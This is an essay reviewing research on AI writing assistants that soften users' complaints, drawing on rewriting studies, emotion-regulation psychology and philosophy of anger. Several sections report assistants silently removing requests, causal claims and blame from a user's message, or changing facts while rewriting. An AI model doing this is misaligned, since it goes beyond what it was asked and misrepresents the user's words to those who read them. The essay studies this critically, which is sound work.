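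These shifts were mostly small. The average score was 0.13 before rewriting and 0.11 afterwards, and a text that started at 0.10 needed to move only slightly more than 0.02 to count as shifted. Because the originals were mildly positive on average, Huber and Niklaus describe the change as a move towards neutral. An angry complaint starts with a negative score, so the same move towards neutral would make it milder. But this is only a guess, because the rewritten texts were student essays and short arguments, not complaints.

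The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. A model can add both positive and negative words without changing the balance between them much, and the studies used different models and instructions. Neither fits the idea that assistants make every text they rewrite more cheerful.

### Who did it, and why

A complaint usually has to establish who did what and what happened as a result. *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) measured several features of language that help establish this. It used 300 first-person stories, some happy and some painful, from sources such as Reddit posts and oral histories. Three models released in 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote each story under three instructions: to improve it, simply to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

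When asked to improve the stories, the models used 14% more emotion words, which counts against the idea that they remove feeling from what people write. In one story, a teenager describes a break-up in long, breathless sentences. GPT-5.4 split them into tidy ones and changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying", but kept "absolutely broken". The rewrite is less immediate, but it keeps the pain and nearly all of what happened.

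Other changes would matter more in a complaint. First-person pronouns fell by 9%, and causal words such as "because" and "therefore" also became less common. Abstract nouns such as "situation" and phrases of hindsight such as "I now realize" became more common. The nurse might write that two patients got their antibiotics late because she was alone. If the assistant changes this to "medication delays in a challenging situation", the manager can no longer tell what caused the delays or what to fix.

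Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the overall change by about a third. The instruction worked well for emotion words, but causal words still declined. Van Nuenen did not test whether readers notice these changes. Personal stories may also need an explicit "because" less than complaints do.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had models rewrite real complaints about US financial companies and told them to preserve every fact. Each complaint was rewritten in 36 styles, such as those of an older or a less educated writer. Two other models then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of them for a factual change that could affect the complaint's outcome, and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. Most of these changes involved amounts, how certain the writer was, who was responsible, or the events and parties in the complaint.

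The two checking models rarely flagged the same rewrites, so the true rate is uncertain, but either figure suggests that a model told to keep the facts usually does. Priest also had the rewriting models put complaints into one plain, polite style and told them to keep every claim and request at its original strength. At least one checker flagged 6.5% of those rewrites, compared with 13.2% of the earlier ones. But people who ask for a "more professional" message do not usually add such an instruction, and none of these rates applies to them.

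### Criticism at a conference

People might be more careful when criticism is part of their job. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software had classed 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated, although the conference forbids them. The researchers selected some 9,000 papers that each had one review written entirely by a person and one entirely by AI.

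The paper is inconsistent about how much more generous the AI reviews were. Its abstract gives the difference as a full point, but its results give average scores of 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of only 0.3. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so paper quality cannot explain the difference. But it could come from the reviewers, since those who hand their work to a model may be less demanding or care less about the result.

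The AI reviews also criticised different things. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to call a paper unclear, while AI reviews more often discussed whether others could reproduce the results or apply the method on a larger scale. An author may therefore never learn that their paper is confusing. Models wrote most of these AI reviews from scratch, though, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a reviewer asks a model to polish a harsh assessment.

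### The manager has an assistant too

In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied difficult workplace emails with a game in which the player works in human resources. In one scenario, a new engineer wants a private office, which company policy does not allow. In another, the player must persuade a new father, hired to work from home, to come back to the office. GPT-4o plays the employee and also judges whether the email has worked.

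People's emails succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% and 54% for the two best models. Models rewrote people's emails to be more formal and empathetic, and changed the bluntest ones most. The rewritten emails often did better than those by either people or models alone. In the private office scenario, emails written by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded about 40% of the time, but people's emails rewritten by these models succeeded nearly every time. A human employee might respond less favorably than GPT-4o, which may simply be biased toward the way models write.

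The player in this game is in the position of the nurse's manager. The results suggest that an assistant could help the manager refuse the request for a second nurse so tactfully that the nurse stops asking, but give little idea whether it could help the nurse. Formality and empathy suit someone who has to deliver bad news, but a complainant may need to be hard to ignore. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a customer of a bureaucratic company may have to use very strong words to get through.

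When researchers told a Qwen 3 model to make emails as informal and unsympathetic as possible, it failed until they showed it examples written by people. A user who asked that model for a curt complaint might have got a polite one.

### How readers respond to a change of tone

Writing tools encouraged a positive tone before ChatGPT existed. In 2018, Arnold and colleagues found that people made more positive remarks about a predictive-text tool that favoured positive words than about one that favoured negative words. Hohenstein and colleagues later studied smart replies, the short answers that a messaging app suggests for an incoming message. According to Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg's *AI-Based Writing Assistants for Emotional Tone* (2026), using positive smart replies made conversations more positive and led people to rate their partners as more cooperative and feel closer to them. Merely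 having the replies available did not have these effects.

A person who taps a smart reply may only want to save time. Hagedorn and colleagues tested whether people would accept explicit advice to change their tone. In two experiments, 1,532 UK adults imagined negotiating over a bicycle repair and wrote one sentence to the shop. A tool then advised them either to sound friendlier to make a good impression or to sound more assertive to get a better offer. Participants could rewrite the sentence themselves or leave it unchanged.

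| Advice | Chose to revise, first experiment | Chose to revise, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sound friendlier | 43.7% | 44.6% |
| Sound more assertive | 48.7% | 52.7% |

The only statistically significant difference, in the second experiment, favoured the assertive advice, although the researchers had expected people to prefer the friendly advice. This counts against premise 1, that preference training rewards comfort, at least for people who are trying to win something. If users are just as happy to sound tougher, a developer seeking their approval has little reason to build a tool that always softens their wording.

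In a third experiment, 408 other people read the messages from the shop's point of view, without knowing about the tool. Assertive revisions made them less willing to make concessions. On a nine-point scale, their willingness fell from 5.20 to 4.71 when the tool had tailored its advice to the writer's message, and from 5.16 to 4.19 when it had not. Friendly revisions improved readers' impression of the writer by about 0.9 points, but the main analysis did not test whether they also made readers more willing to make concessions.

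So a writer can lose by sounding tougher, which lends some support to an assistant that calms complaints. Earlier research on negotiation, however, found that anger can win larger concessions. One explanation is that readers take anger as a sign that the angry person will reject a bad offer. The people playing the shop had little reason to worry about rejection, because they had no real customer to lose. The nurse's manager would have more reason to worry, especially if the message still contained the warning about the safety office.

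Sometimes an AI system is the first reader of a complaint. Priest had three such systems decide what customers should receive, from nothing to money. Changing the relevant facts had an effect 49 to 387 times larger than the largest gap between writing styles. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when the complaint was edited to add a documented bank error and a loss than when it was edited to make the problem the customer's own mistake. Rewriting complaints in a plain, polite style barely reduced this sensitivity to facts.

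The writing styles in that experiment reflected age, place, education and social status, so the results don't show how the systems would treat rage. But they suggest that if an AI read the complaint, the nurse would lose little by sounding polite and could lose a lot if the rewrite left out that the manager had called nobody.

### The case for a calmer complaint

The nurse asked for help, and she presumably wants a second nurse more than she wants the manager to know she is furious. A colleague who read the message might also tell her to delete the swearing. If the calmer message gets her the second nurse, it has served her purpose, although there is a separate moral objection to asking a wronged person to sound calm.

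Evidence suggests that assistants help complaints succeed. In a 2023 study of complaints to the US regulator, Shin and Kim found that complaints AI had probably written won compensation more often than others. Two later reviews, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), both report this advantage but give very different figures for its size. People who used AI in its first months may have had better cases or more experience dealing with companies, which could explain some of the advantage.

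An experiment by the same researchers avoids that problem by comparing versions of the same complaints. Participants thought complaints rewritten by ChatGPT were more likely to win compensation, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* puts the increase at 2.8 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The AI complaints in the regulator's records were more polite, more coherent and easier to read. A company may respond better to a clear account of what went wrong, whatever its tone. Huber and Niklaus similarly found that two reviewers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the rewritten argument 79% of the time, though they agreed on only about two-thirds of the texts.

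This defence works much better for changes of tone than for the other six edits to the nurse's message. The edited message doesn't ask for a second nurse, so she is unlikely to get one tonight. Asking the assistant to make the message more professional also didn't mean she agreed to excuse her manager. She can restore what the assistant cut only if she notices that it is missing.

Assistants may also increase the number of complaints, which would count against premise 3. Someone who finds formal writing difficult, or is writing in a second language, might never have complained without one. Many of the 17.7% of complaints that AI wrote or substantially changed could come from such people, or equally from people who would have complained anyway and wanted to save time. A randomised trial could settle this by counting complaints. It would also need to ask each person beforehand whom they blamed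 and what they wanted, and then check how much of that reached the reader.

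## What psychology knows about holding back negative feelings

Premise 3 claims that assistants lead people to express less distress and anger. If so, those people may lose something valuable, as premise 4 claims, or they may be better off. Which is true depends partly on what holding back a feeling does to a person. Psychologists have run experiments on this since at least the early 1990s, but nearly all of these experiments concern people who hide their feelings from other people, so the results may not hold for people using assistants.

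### Five points at which a person can change an emotion

Much of this research uses a model developed by James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford University. Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, treats an emotion as a process. A person enters a situation, attends to some part of it and gives that part a meaning. If the meaning matters to her, it sets off changes in her feelings, behaviour and body. She can intervene at any of five points in this process, and so can an assistant trying to help her.

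| Point | What the nurse might do | What an assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing the situation | Stop taking night shifts | Suggest looking for another job |
| 2. Changing the situation | Demand a second nurse | Draft the demand |
| 3. Directing attention | Watch a film to forget the shift | Change the subject |
| 4. Changing the meaning | Decide that her manager was overstretched too | Suggest that her manager was overstretched too |
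| 5. Changing the response | Keep her voice level in front of the manager | Suggest slow breathing, or take the fury out of her message |

Reappraisal, changing a feeling by thinking differently about its cause, belongs at the fourth point. Expressive suppression, hiding the outward signs of a feeling one already has, belongs at the fifth. Thought suppression means pushing an unwanted thought out of mind, so it fits best at the third. It is easy to confuse with expressive suppression, but someone can hide her grief at work while thinking only about her husband's death.

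Acceptance, which means letting a feeling be there without judging it, is harder to place. It is closest to the fourth point, although the person comes to see the feeling differently rather than the event that caused it.

Gross mainly argues that the effects of regulating an emotion depend on when the regulation happens. Reappraisal acts early, so it should weaken the whole emotion and leave less to hide. Expressive suppression acts late, so it should leave the feeling intact and take effort for as long as the feeling lasts. He does not consider any strategy good or bad in itself, and notes that the same techniques can help medical staff do their work and help torturers ignore their victims' pain.

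The model makes it harder to argue that assistants do harm. An assistant that offers the nurse another way of seeing her manager is encouraging reappraisal, which usually has good outcomes in this research. The evidence against expressive suppression applies to an assistant only if the assistant gets people to hide what they feel.

### What hiding a feeling does to the body and memory

In 1993, Gross and Levenson had people watch a film and told some of them to behave so that an onlooker could not tell they were feeling anything. These participants showed less emotion but reported feeling just as much. They moved less and their hearts slowed. Other measures, including the skin's electrical response, suggested more activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action.

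The two researchers' later study, *Hiding feelings* (1997), used a sad, a neutral and an amusing film. Ninety women hid their reactions and 90 just watched. Hiding reactions raised sympathetic activation of the heart and blood vessels during the sad and amusing films, but had no bodily effect during the neutral one. The strain therefore seems to come from resisting an urge to show a feeling, since keeping still during the neutral film did not produce it. Hiding reactions also made the women less amused but, according to Gross, did not reduce negative feelings such as sadness.

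Gross compared suppression with reappraisal by showing participants a short film of an arm amputation. Those who hid their disgust (suppression) felt as much of it as those who just watched, and their sympathetic activation rose more. Those who thought about the film in a way that kept them from reacting (reappraisal) felt and showed less disgust, with no extra activation.

Across twelve experiments, people who suppressed their feelings during a stressful task had slightly stronger bodily reactions than control participants, by 0.20 standard deviations on average. A difference of that size means that about 58% of the people suppressing would react more strongly than the average control participant. Some older experiments found the reverse. In one, people who hid their reactions while waiting for a painful shock were less aroused, perhaps because hiding pain differs from hiding emotion.

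Suppression also impairs memory. In an experiment that Gross describes, participants watched a husband confess to an affair and fight with his wife. Those who hid their reactions remembered less of what they had seen and heard. In another experiment, with slides, people who hid their reactions recalled less of the verbal information about each slide but recognised the pictures as well as other participants did. Gross attributes this to their using words to instruct themselves, for example to keep their faces still. Participants who viewed the slides with a doctor's detachment did not have this difficulty recalling the verbal information.

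If these harms come from the effort of hiding feelings, a nurse whose assistant tones down her message mostly avoids them, because the assistant does the work. She would face them the next morning if she had to look as calm in a meeting as her message sounded.

### What it does to the other person

Butler, Egloff and colleagues (2003), in *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression*, had pairs of women who did not know each other discuss an upsetting topic. In the first of two experiments, they gave one woman in each pair a randomly chosen instruction to hide her feelings, to reappraise, or to respond naturally. Her partner did not know about the instruction. Only hiding feelings disrupted the conversation, and only the partners of women who hid their feelings had larger rises in blood pressure.

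In the second experiment, blood pressure rose more in both women when one of them was hiding her feelings. These pairs also had less rapport and were less likely to form a relationship. The women who hid their feelings felt worse, unlike the people who hid their reactions to films. A film doesn't change with its viewer's expression, but a stranger who gets no response may become less warm, which could make the conversation more unpleasant for both.

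Showing distress can also bring help. *Smiling won’t make you feel better, but it might make people like you more* describes two experiments in which participants said they were more likely to help a person who expressed a negative emotion. This modestly supports premise 4, because it suggests that expressing distress can be valuable even if it brings no relief. If the widow tells her sister she is fine, her sister has less reason to come over on Sunday.

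### People who usually keep their feelings to themselves

Laboratory experiments last minutes or hours. To study longer-term effects, Gross and John (2003), in *Individual Differences in Two Emotion Regulation Processes*, asked students how they usually deal with their emotions. Their ten-item questionnaire measures suppression with items such as "I keep my emotions to myself" and reappraisal with items about changing how one thinks. They tested it on 1,483 undergraduates, and smaller groups also answered questions about their lives.

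The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower a student would be expected to score on each measure if she scored one standard deviation higher on the habit.

| Measure | Habitual suppression | Habitual reappraisal |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms (three scales) | +0.23 to +0.27 | −0.23 to −0.29 |
| Life satisfaction | −0.34 | +0.30 |
| Emotional support from others | −0.48 | +0.02 |
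| Sharing negative feelings | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Feeling inauthentic | +0.47 | −0.05 |

The figures for emotional support and inauthenticity under reappraisal are too close to zero to be meaningful. Students who suppressed more also ruminated slightly more. Gross and John suggest that expressing emotions can change an upsetting situation, so people who hide their emotions remain in the situation and keep thinking about it.

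Habitual suppressors also felt more negative emotion than others. This link almost disappeared, falling from 0.39 to 0.03 on one measure, when Gross and John controlled for how inauthentic the students felt. The distress may therefore come from knowing that one is putting on a front. The analysis included only 49 students, but it suggests that an assistant's edits could eventually cause the same discomfort in a person who sends messages every day that do not sound like her.

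Gross and John acknowledge that none of this shows that suppression makes people depressed. A depressed student may keep quiet because she has nobody safe to talk to. *Social Support Predicts Differential Use, but not Differential Effectiveness, of Expressive Suppression* gives some support to that reading with data from daily life. People hid their feelings less and shared them more when they felt better supported. Within the same person over time, hiding feelings went with slightly more negative feeling (an average correlation of 0.12). Sharing them went with slightly more positive feeling (0.10) but was not linked to negative feeling. Telling someone about sadness may bring people closer without reducing the sadness.

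The largest recent meta-analysis, *Emotion regulation and mental health across cultures* (2025), combined 249 articles covering 150,474 people in 37 countries and regions. It found that the link between suppression and poor mental health was stronger in younger groups, in competitive cultures, and in cultures that researchers class as indulgent, meaning they give people more freedom to enjoy themselves. If the link is causal, young adults in such cultures have the most to lose from hiding their feelings. Young adults are also the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, at least in the United States.

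### Pressure from others not to feel bad

Research on social pressure is more relevant to assistants than research on hiding facial expressions. An assistant can give users the impression that they ought to feel better, but it doesn't make them keep a straight face.

Bastian, Kuppens and colleagues, in *Feeling Bad About Being Sad*, propose that social pressure not to feel sad can backfire. When a sad person believes that others expect her not to feel that way, she compares herself with that standard and falls short. She then thinks less of herself for being sad, which makes her sadder.

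The first study asked 123 students in Australia about feeling depressed, sad, anxious or stressed. Students who believed others expected them not to have these feelings were more likely to dislike themselves for having them. Students' expectations of themselves had a weaker link with self-dislike. In the second study, of 122 Australian and 100 Japanese students, these personal expectations had no clear link with self-dislike. Students who felt more pressure from others disliked themselves more and had negative feelings more often.

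The difference between the two kinds of expectation helps us judge assistants. A widow who asks to be cheered up is acting on her own wish to feel better, and these results give little reason to refuse her. If an assistant tells her to take a breath when she has not asked to be calmed, it may seem to be holding her to someone else's standard, which might be why some ChatGPT users felt infantilized.

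Two experiments by Bastian and colleagues support a causal effect. In research of this kind, participants feel stronger or longer-lasting negative emotions after reading mock articles about the social cost of negative emotion. The increase is temporary, and the articles describe what people in general think, so a single reply from an assistant might have a different effect.

For *Perceiving social pressure not to feel negative predicts depressive symptoms*, Dejonckheere, Bastian and colleagues recruited 112 online workers with raised depression scores. Every evening for 30 days, participants rated their symptoms and how much pressure they had felt from others not to be depressed or anxious. More pressure on one day predicted worse symptoms the next, even after allowing for the first day's symptoms. Worse symptoms did not predict more pressure the next day, which makes it less likely that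 people imagined disapproval because they were depressed. Something else, such as an ongoing argument at home, could still have caused both the pressure and the symptoms.

*Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being* (Dejonckheere, Rhee and colleagues, 2022) reports a later survey by the same research group, covering 7,443 people in 40 countries. People who felt more pressure to be happy, or not to be sad, fared worse on every measure of wellbeing, though some of the correlations were as low as 0.05. The links were stronger in countries with happier populations, perhaps because an unhappy person there sees more people who appear to meet the standard. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the pressure caused the lower wellbeing.

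This evidence counts against only some of what assistants do. GPT-5.6 usually writes that a person's feeling is understandable, which tells her that she is allowed to feel it. Dismissive replies and unrequested reminders to calm down are much closer to the pressure in these studies. The studies also leave out anger. Bastian and colleagues asked only about feelings such as sadness and anxiety, so their results apply better to the widow than to the nurse.

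### Accepting a feeling without accepting its cause

Ford and colleagues (2018), in *The psychological health benefits of accepting negative emotions and thoughts*, ran three studies of the opposite attitude, accepting feelings and thoughts without judging them. Among 1,003 people, those who usually did this had better psychological health, even after controlling for how much they reappraised or ruminated. In the second study, 156 people did a standard stressful task in the laboratory, and the more accepting ones reacted less negatively. In the third, of 222 people, the more accepting ones felt less negative emotion during daily stresses, and this accounted for the link between acceptance and better psychological health six months later.

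The researchers measured how accepting people already were rather than teaching them to be more accepting, so a calmer temperament might explain some of the results. The link with psychological health held for accepting one's feelings and thoughts but not for accepting one's situation, a distinction that matters for complaints.

An assistant can encourage people to accept their feelings or to accept the situation that caused them. Suppose a nurse is angry that her ward is short-staffed. Telling her "It makes sense that you're furious" helps her accept her anger and leaves her free to demand a second nurse. If the assistant says "Short staffing is part of the job", it is asking her to accept the conditions on the ward. The two replies may calm her equally well. Models often suggest only ways of coping or thinking, which risks encouraging her to accept the short staffing along with her anger.

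### When holding back costs little or helps

Much of the evidence against suppression comes from studies of Western participants. *Emotion regulation and culture* (2007) found that Americans with Western European values responded less to their conversation partners when told to suppress their feelings, and that their partners saw them more negatively. These effects were smaller for people with more Asian values. *Suppression Benefits Boys in Taiwan* (Yeh, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) summarises an earlier meta-analysis in which the correlation between suppression and signs of poor mental health was 0.19 in Western samples and 0.06 in Eastern ones. Suppression would account for nearly 4% of the differences between people in the Western samples and less than half of 1% in the Eastern ones.

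One explanation is that suppression means different things in different places. Where people value harmony, someone who hides her anger at a friend may be looking after the friendship and may not feel false. She may also use the pause to reappraise the situation. In two groups of Taiwanese teenagers, Yeh and colleagues found that boys who suppressed more also reappraised more, while girls showed no clear pattern. Reappraisal seemed to protect the boys from the harms of suppression. The benefit came from combining the two, so the finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

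The cultural exception may not hold everywhere, though. *Emotion Regulation Flexibility and Tendency Differentially Predict Mental Health Across Cultures* draws on repeated surveys of 241 people in China and 257 in Germany during their daily lives. In both countries, those who tended to suppress their emotions had more symptoms.

The effects of regulating emotions also depend on the setting. *Emotion Regulation Questionnaire-Adapted and Individual Differences in Emotion Regulation* (Seixas, Pignault and Houssemand, 2021) cites evidence that hiding emotions can lead to better long-term adjustment in adverse conditions. A nurse with a vindictive manager, for example, may be wise to look calm until she has found another job. The paper also cites evidence that reappraisal can do harm when a person is under great stress that she could do something about.

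That second finding weakens the defence that assistants merely encourage a healthy strategy. The nurse's problem has a remedy, but she may stop asking for it if she comes to see the shortage as nobody's fault. Some research also links reappraisal to less political action.

#### Pushing a thought away

Psychologists long warned against suppressing thoughts because of a 1987 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues. Students who tried not to think about a white bear kept thinking about it. When later allowed to think about the bear, they did so more often than students who had been told to think about it from the start. Many therapists have therefore advised against pushing distressing thoughts away, in case they come back stronger.

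Mamat and Anderson (2023) tested that advice in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*. Over three days, they trained 120 adults from 16 countries online to block either fearful or neutral thoughts. The suppressed fears became less vivid and less upsetting, and they did not rebound. After the training, participants reported less anxiety and depression. The improvement in depression was still there three months later, and people with high anxiety or post-traumatic stress benefited most.

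An assistant that changes the subject when a user returns to the same fear may therefore help her. But the training taught people to control which thoughts came to mind, not to hide their fears from anyone. A feared future event is also different from an unsafe ward that the nurse will return to tonight.

#### Letting anger out

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants to examine the common belief that anger builds up unless people release it. Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing, relaxation and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations on average. Activities that excite the body, such as hitting a punchbag or going for a run, made almost no difference on average (0.02).

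"Take a breath" is therefore sound advice for someone who wants to be less angry, and an assistant that urged the nurse to vent would probably not relieve her. This is the best evidence for assistants that calm users. People in Hu's experiment did feel less stressed after venting, but stress is different from anger, and they received a reply, whereas someone hitting a punchbag gets no sympathy.

The meta-analysis measured how angry and aggressive people were, not whether anything was done about what had angered them. Hitting a punchbag and telling a manager that she left two patients without their antibiotics may both count as expressing anger, but only the second can lead to changes on the ward. The meta-analysis undermines the idea that expressing anger is good for people because it discharges the anger. Premise 4 does not depend on that idea if expressing anger has some other value, such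 as informing someone who can put things right.

### What carries over to assistants

Some of these findings apply directly, because a user would be doing what the participants did. Others apply by analogy, because a program takes the place of a person or does what the participants did themselves.

| Inference about a user | Type | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| If she hides her feelings from the people around her, they may feel less close to her | Direct | Whether assistants make people hide more |
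| If she does the breathing exercise, she will probably be less angry | Direct | Whether she does it, and what she would have done with the anger |
| If she comes to believe a kinder explanation, she will feel better | Direct | Whether the explanation is true, and whether she could have fixed the problem |
| If an assistant softens her message, she will bear the costs of suppression | Analogy | Whether costs remain when a program does the hiding |
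| If an assistant dismisses her sadness, she will feel worse about being sad | Analogy | Whether people take a program's reply as a sign of what others expect |
| If it soothes her every day for years, she will become more isolated or depressed | Weak analogy | Almost everything, since the long-term evidence is correlational and concerns people who hide their feelings |

There is also a reason to expect the opposite effect. According to Gross and John, people who habitually suppress their feelings do so partly because they want others to accept and like them. A person may worry less about what a program thinks of her, and may tell it things she has told nobody. An assistant could therefore lead her to express more overall but less to other people. Studies that only measure whether she suppresses her feelings would miss this change, because they don't measure whom she hides them from.

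One experiment could test most of the analogies. Researchers would recruit people who are upset, some about a loss and some about a grievance that another person could remedy, and randomly assign each to write about it to one of four programs. The first would say that the feeling makes sense and ask for more, the second would offer a kinder interpretation, the third would tell the person to calm down, and the fourth would save the text without replying. The fourth group is needed because writing may bring relief on its own.

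Every evening for a month, participants would report their mood, the people they had told, and any feelings they had hidden. They would also answer the diary study's questions about social pressure, once about people and once about the program. Independent judges would read the original grievances and decide which were sound, and researchers would record which of those the participants pursued. If half of the people with sound grievances would normally complain, the study would need about 390 such people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%.

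If people told to calm down felt more pressure and were sadder the next day than those who got no reply, the analogy with social pressure would hold. If people who received the kinder interpretation felt better and still pursued their grievances as often, premises 3 and 4 would be much weaker for individuals. It would be worrying if they felt better but dropped sound complaints, because each could truthfully report that the assistant had helped.

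## Anger, dissent and the cost of being calmed

Letting go of anger can improve a person's mood but leave her without something she would have got by staying angry, such as a repair. Premise 4 is that some of the expression people lose is legitimate and valuable. Anger might be valuable for what it achieves, which psychologists can study, or in itself, which is a question for philosophers.

Suppose a tenant's boiler breaks in January, and nineteen days later his flat is still cold. His landlord has twice promised an engineer and sent nobody. The tenant is furious, but his lease ends in March and she can decline to renew it.

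### When anger fits the facts

In 1965 the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley debated at the Cambridge Union whether the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans. Baldwin spoke of people who had picked the cotton and built the railroads without pay. Buckley agreed that the situation was "dastardly", but asked what anyone should do about it now and warned that a radical confrontation would end in a fight. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) objects that replies like Buckley's address only whether anger is useful, not whether it is justified.

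1. To be angry about something is to see it as a wrong. A disappointed person only wishes it had gone differently.
2. Anger can therefore fit the facts or fail to fit them.
3. Whether it fits does not depend on its consequences.
4. Anger that fits has some value of its own.
5. When such anger would make matters worse, the person therefore has real reasons on both sides, and the bad consequences do not automatically win.
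6. Victims of injustice face this choice through no fault of their own, and having to face it is a further injustice.

Srinivasan calls anger apt when a person knows of a real moral violation, is angry because of it, and is no angrier than it warrants. The tenant's anger meets this standard. It would not if the boiler had failed only an hour ago, because nobody would be to blame. If he got angry at everything the landlord did, his anger would have little to do with the boiler. Lifelong hatred of her would be out of proportion.

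Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, argues that anger can be justified even when the person's own reason for being angry is not the fact that justifies it. This matters for assistants, which see only the reasons users give. The tenant might write that he is furious because the landlord hung up on him. An assistant that considered only that remark could decide he was overreacting and miss the nineteen days without heat.

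Srinivasan argues that whether anger is justified is separate from its consequences. She imagines an unfaithful lover who tells his partner not to be angry because it will only make him cheat more. His prediction may be correct, but it gives her no reason to think her anger is mistaken, and he wrongs her again by answering her this way.

It is harder to show that apt anger has value of its own. Srinivasan describes someone who holds all the right beliefs about injustice and acts on them, but feels nothing. She thinks this person lacks something, like someone who knows that a painting is beautiful but cannot appreciate it. An angry person also calls on others to recognise the wrong. A sceptic can answer that only actions matter. Srinivasan replies that, by the same reasoning, beauty and knowledge would be valuable only for their usefulness, a result some sceptics will accept. Even readers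 who agree with her may think the tenant's anger is worth much less than a working boiler.

### Being made to choose

Srinivasan calls the injustice in the sixth step affective injustice, where "affective" means to do with feelings. The landlord wrongs the tenant by leaving him without heat. If she would also respond to an angry letter by ending his lease, he must either give up his anger or risk his home. The burden is heaviest for people others already think of as violent or shrill, because listeners dismiss their anger more readily. A tenant the landlord sees as a reasonable professional might lose his temper and still get the boiler fixed.

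Srinivasan accepts that giving up anger can be a sacrifice worth making. She also worries that telling victims to nurse their anger can mean using a suffering person for a cause. Baldwin himself said in 1961 that the first problem was how to control his rage so that it wouldn't destroy him.

She objects to advice that treats the backlash against anger as a fact of nature and makes the victim responsible for avoiding it. An assistant may be right that the landlord would respond better to a polite letter. It could tell the tenant, "You have every reason to be angry. Your landlord may use an angry letter as an excuse, so here is a version that doesn't give her one." This is the same practical advice as "try to stay calm", but it doesn't imply that his anger is the problem.

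### Tone policing and the work of staying calm

Tone policing means criticising how a person complains instead of answering the complaint. The landlord would be tone policing if she refused to discuss the boiler until the tenant was civil. A related move is to treat anger as a symptom. When a sexist man attributes a woman's anger to her being shrill, as Srinivasan describes, he discourages anyone from asking whether she has reason to be angry. An assistant can have a similar effect while sounding kind. If it tells the nurse that everything feels worse after a night shift, it may be right, but it attributes her anger to tiredness and ignores her sixteen patients.

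An assistant that softens a letter at the user's request is not policing anyone's tone. But if most people had their complaints softened this way, readers might find an angry letter from someone without an assistant even easier to dismiss.

In *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation*, Archer and Mills ask what oppressed people would have to do to obey a demand to calm down. They go through the standard strategies for regulating emotion and find a drawback in each. The table applies their reasoning to the tenant.

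| Strategy | What the tenant might do | What it might cost him |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the situation | Stop contacting the landlord | Any influence over the repair |
| Attend to something else | Put on a film whenever he notices the cold | Knowledge of how the landlord operates |
| Think about it differently | Decide that she is doing her best | A correct judgement that she has wronged him |
| Hide the anger | Write cheerfully while seething | His health, and perhaps a row with a neighbour who did nothing |

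Archer and Mills conclude that victims face a dilemma, because the first three strategies make the wrong harder to fight and the last harms the person who uses it. They base the claim about harm on research on expressive suppression, whose effects are often modest. For the other three strategies, they rely mostly on reasoning and examples.

They make exceptions that matter for assistants. They know of no harm in counting to ten before expressing anger, and regard it as managing communication more than emotion. They also see value in avoiding upsetting situations when people do it for their own sake. A tenant who asks for help calming down enough to write a clear letter is much closer to counting to ten than to giving in to a demand.

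Archer and Mills also point out that taking a broader view can make people angrier. A woman who connects one incident of harassment with many others may see a pattern she had missed. The tenant might have thought the delay was due to his landlord's disorganisation until he learned that she had left four other flats cold. Whether reappraisal calms people therefore depends on which facts the new interpretation includes.

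### The case against anger

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that anger is almost never apt. Like Aristotle and the Stoics, she thinks anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. If the tenant believes the landlord's suffering would make up for his cold nights, he is mistaken, because it would not undo them. If he wants to lower her status, he might succeed, but he would be caring about status rather than justice. Either way, he would do better to drop the anger and pursue the repair.

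Nussbaum allows one exception, which she calls transition-anger. It is outrage that turns at once to preventing further harm. This makes her view much stronger than a plea for calm. The tenant can still call the landlord's conduct outrageous and demand heat by Friday without wishing the landlord harm.

Anger also has practical disadvantages. Another philosopher, Glen Pettigrove, argues that it impairs reasoning, and both he and Nussbaum warn that it alienates possible allies and worsens conflict. Martin Luther King wrote that fiery oratory in Black neighbourhoods could "reap nothing but grief". Anger may also harm other people, as it would if the tenant's threats led the landlord to evict the whole building. Srinivasan grants that such harm gives a person moral as well as selfish reasons to avoid anger, and she assumes for the sake of argument that anger generally makes things worse.

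The bicycle-repair experiment by Hagedorn and colleagues gives some support to the claim that a harsh tone loses an audience. Openly hostile messages might have done worse than the assertive ones they tested, though a landlord, unlike the readers in the experiment, could lose a real customer.

Srinivasan replies to Nussbaum that angry people often want recognition, not revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the pain she has caused. That understanding might hurt the friend, but unrelated suffering, such as a broken leg, would not be a substitute. The Nation's *Would Politics Be Better Off Without Anger?* similarly argues that probably few angry victims of racism think the suffering of racists would undo the racism.

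A calm tone may not persuade the audience either. According to work on "white fragility" cited by Archer and Mills, even a calm discussion of race can make white people defensive. A landlord who has ignored two polite messages may well ignore a third.

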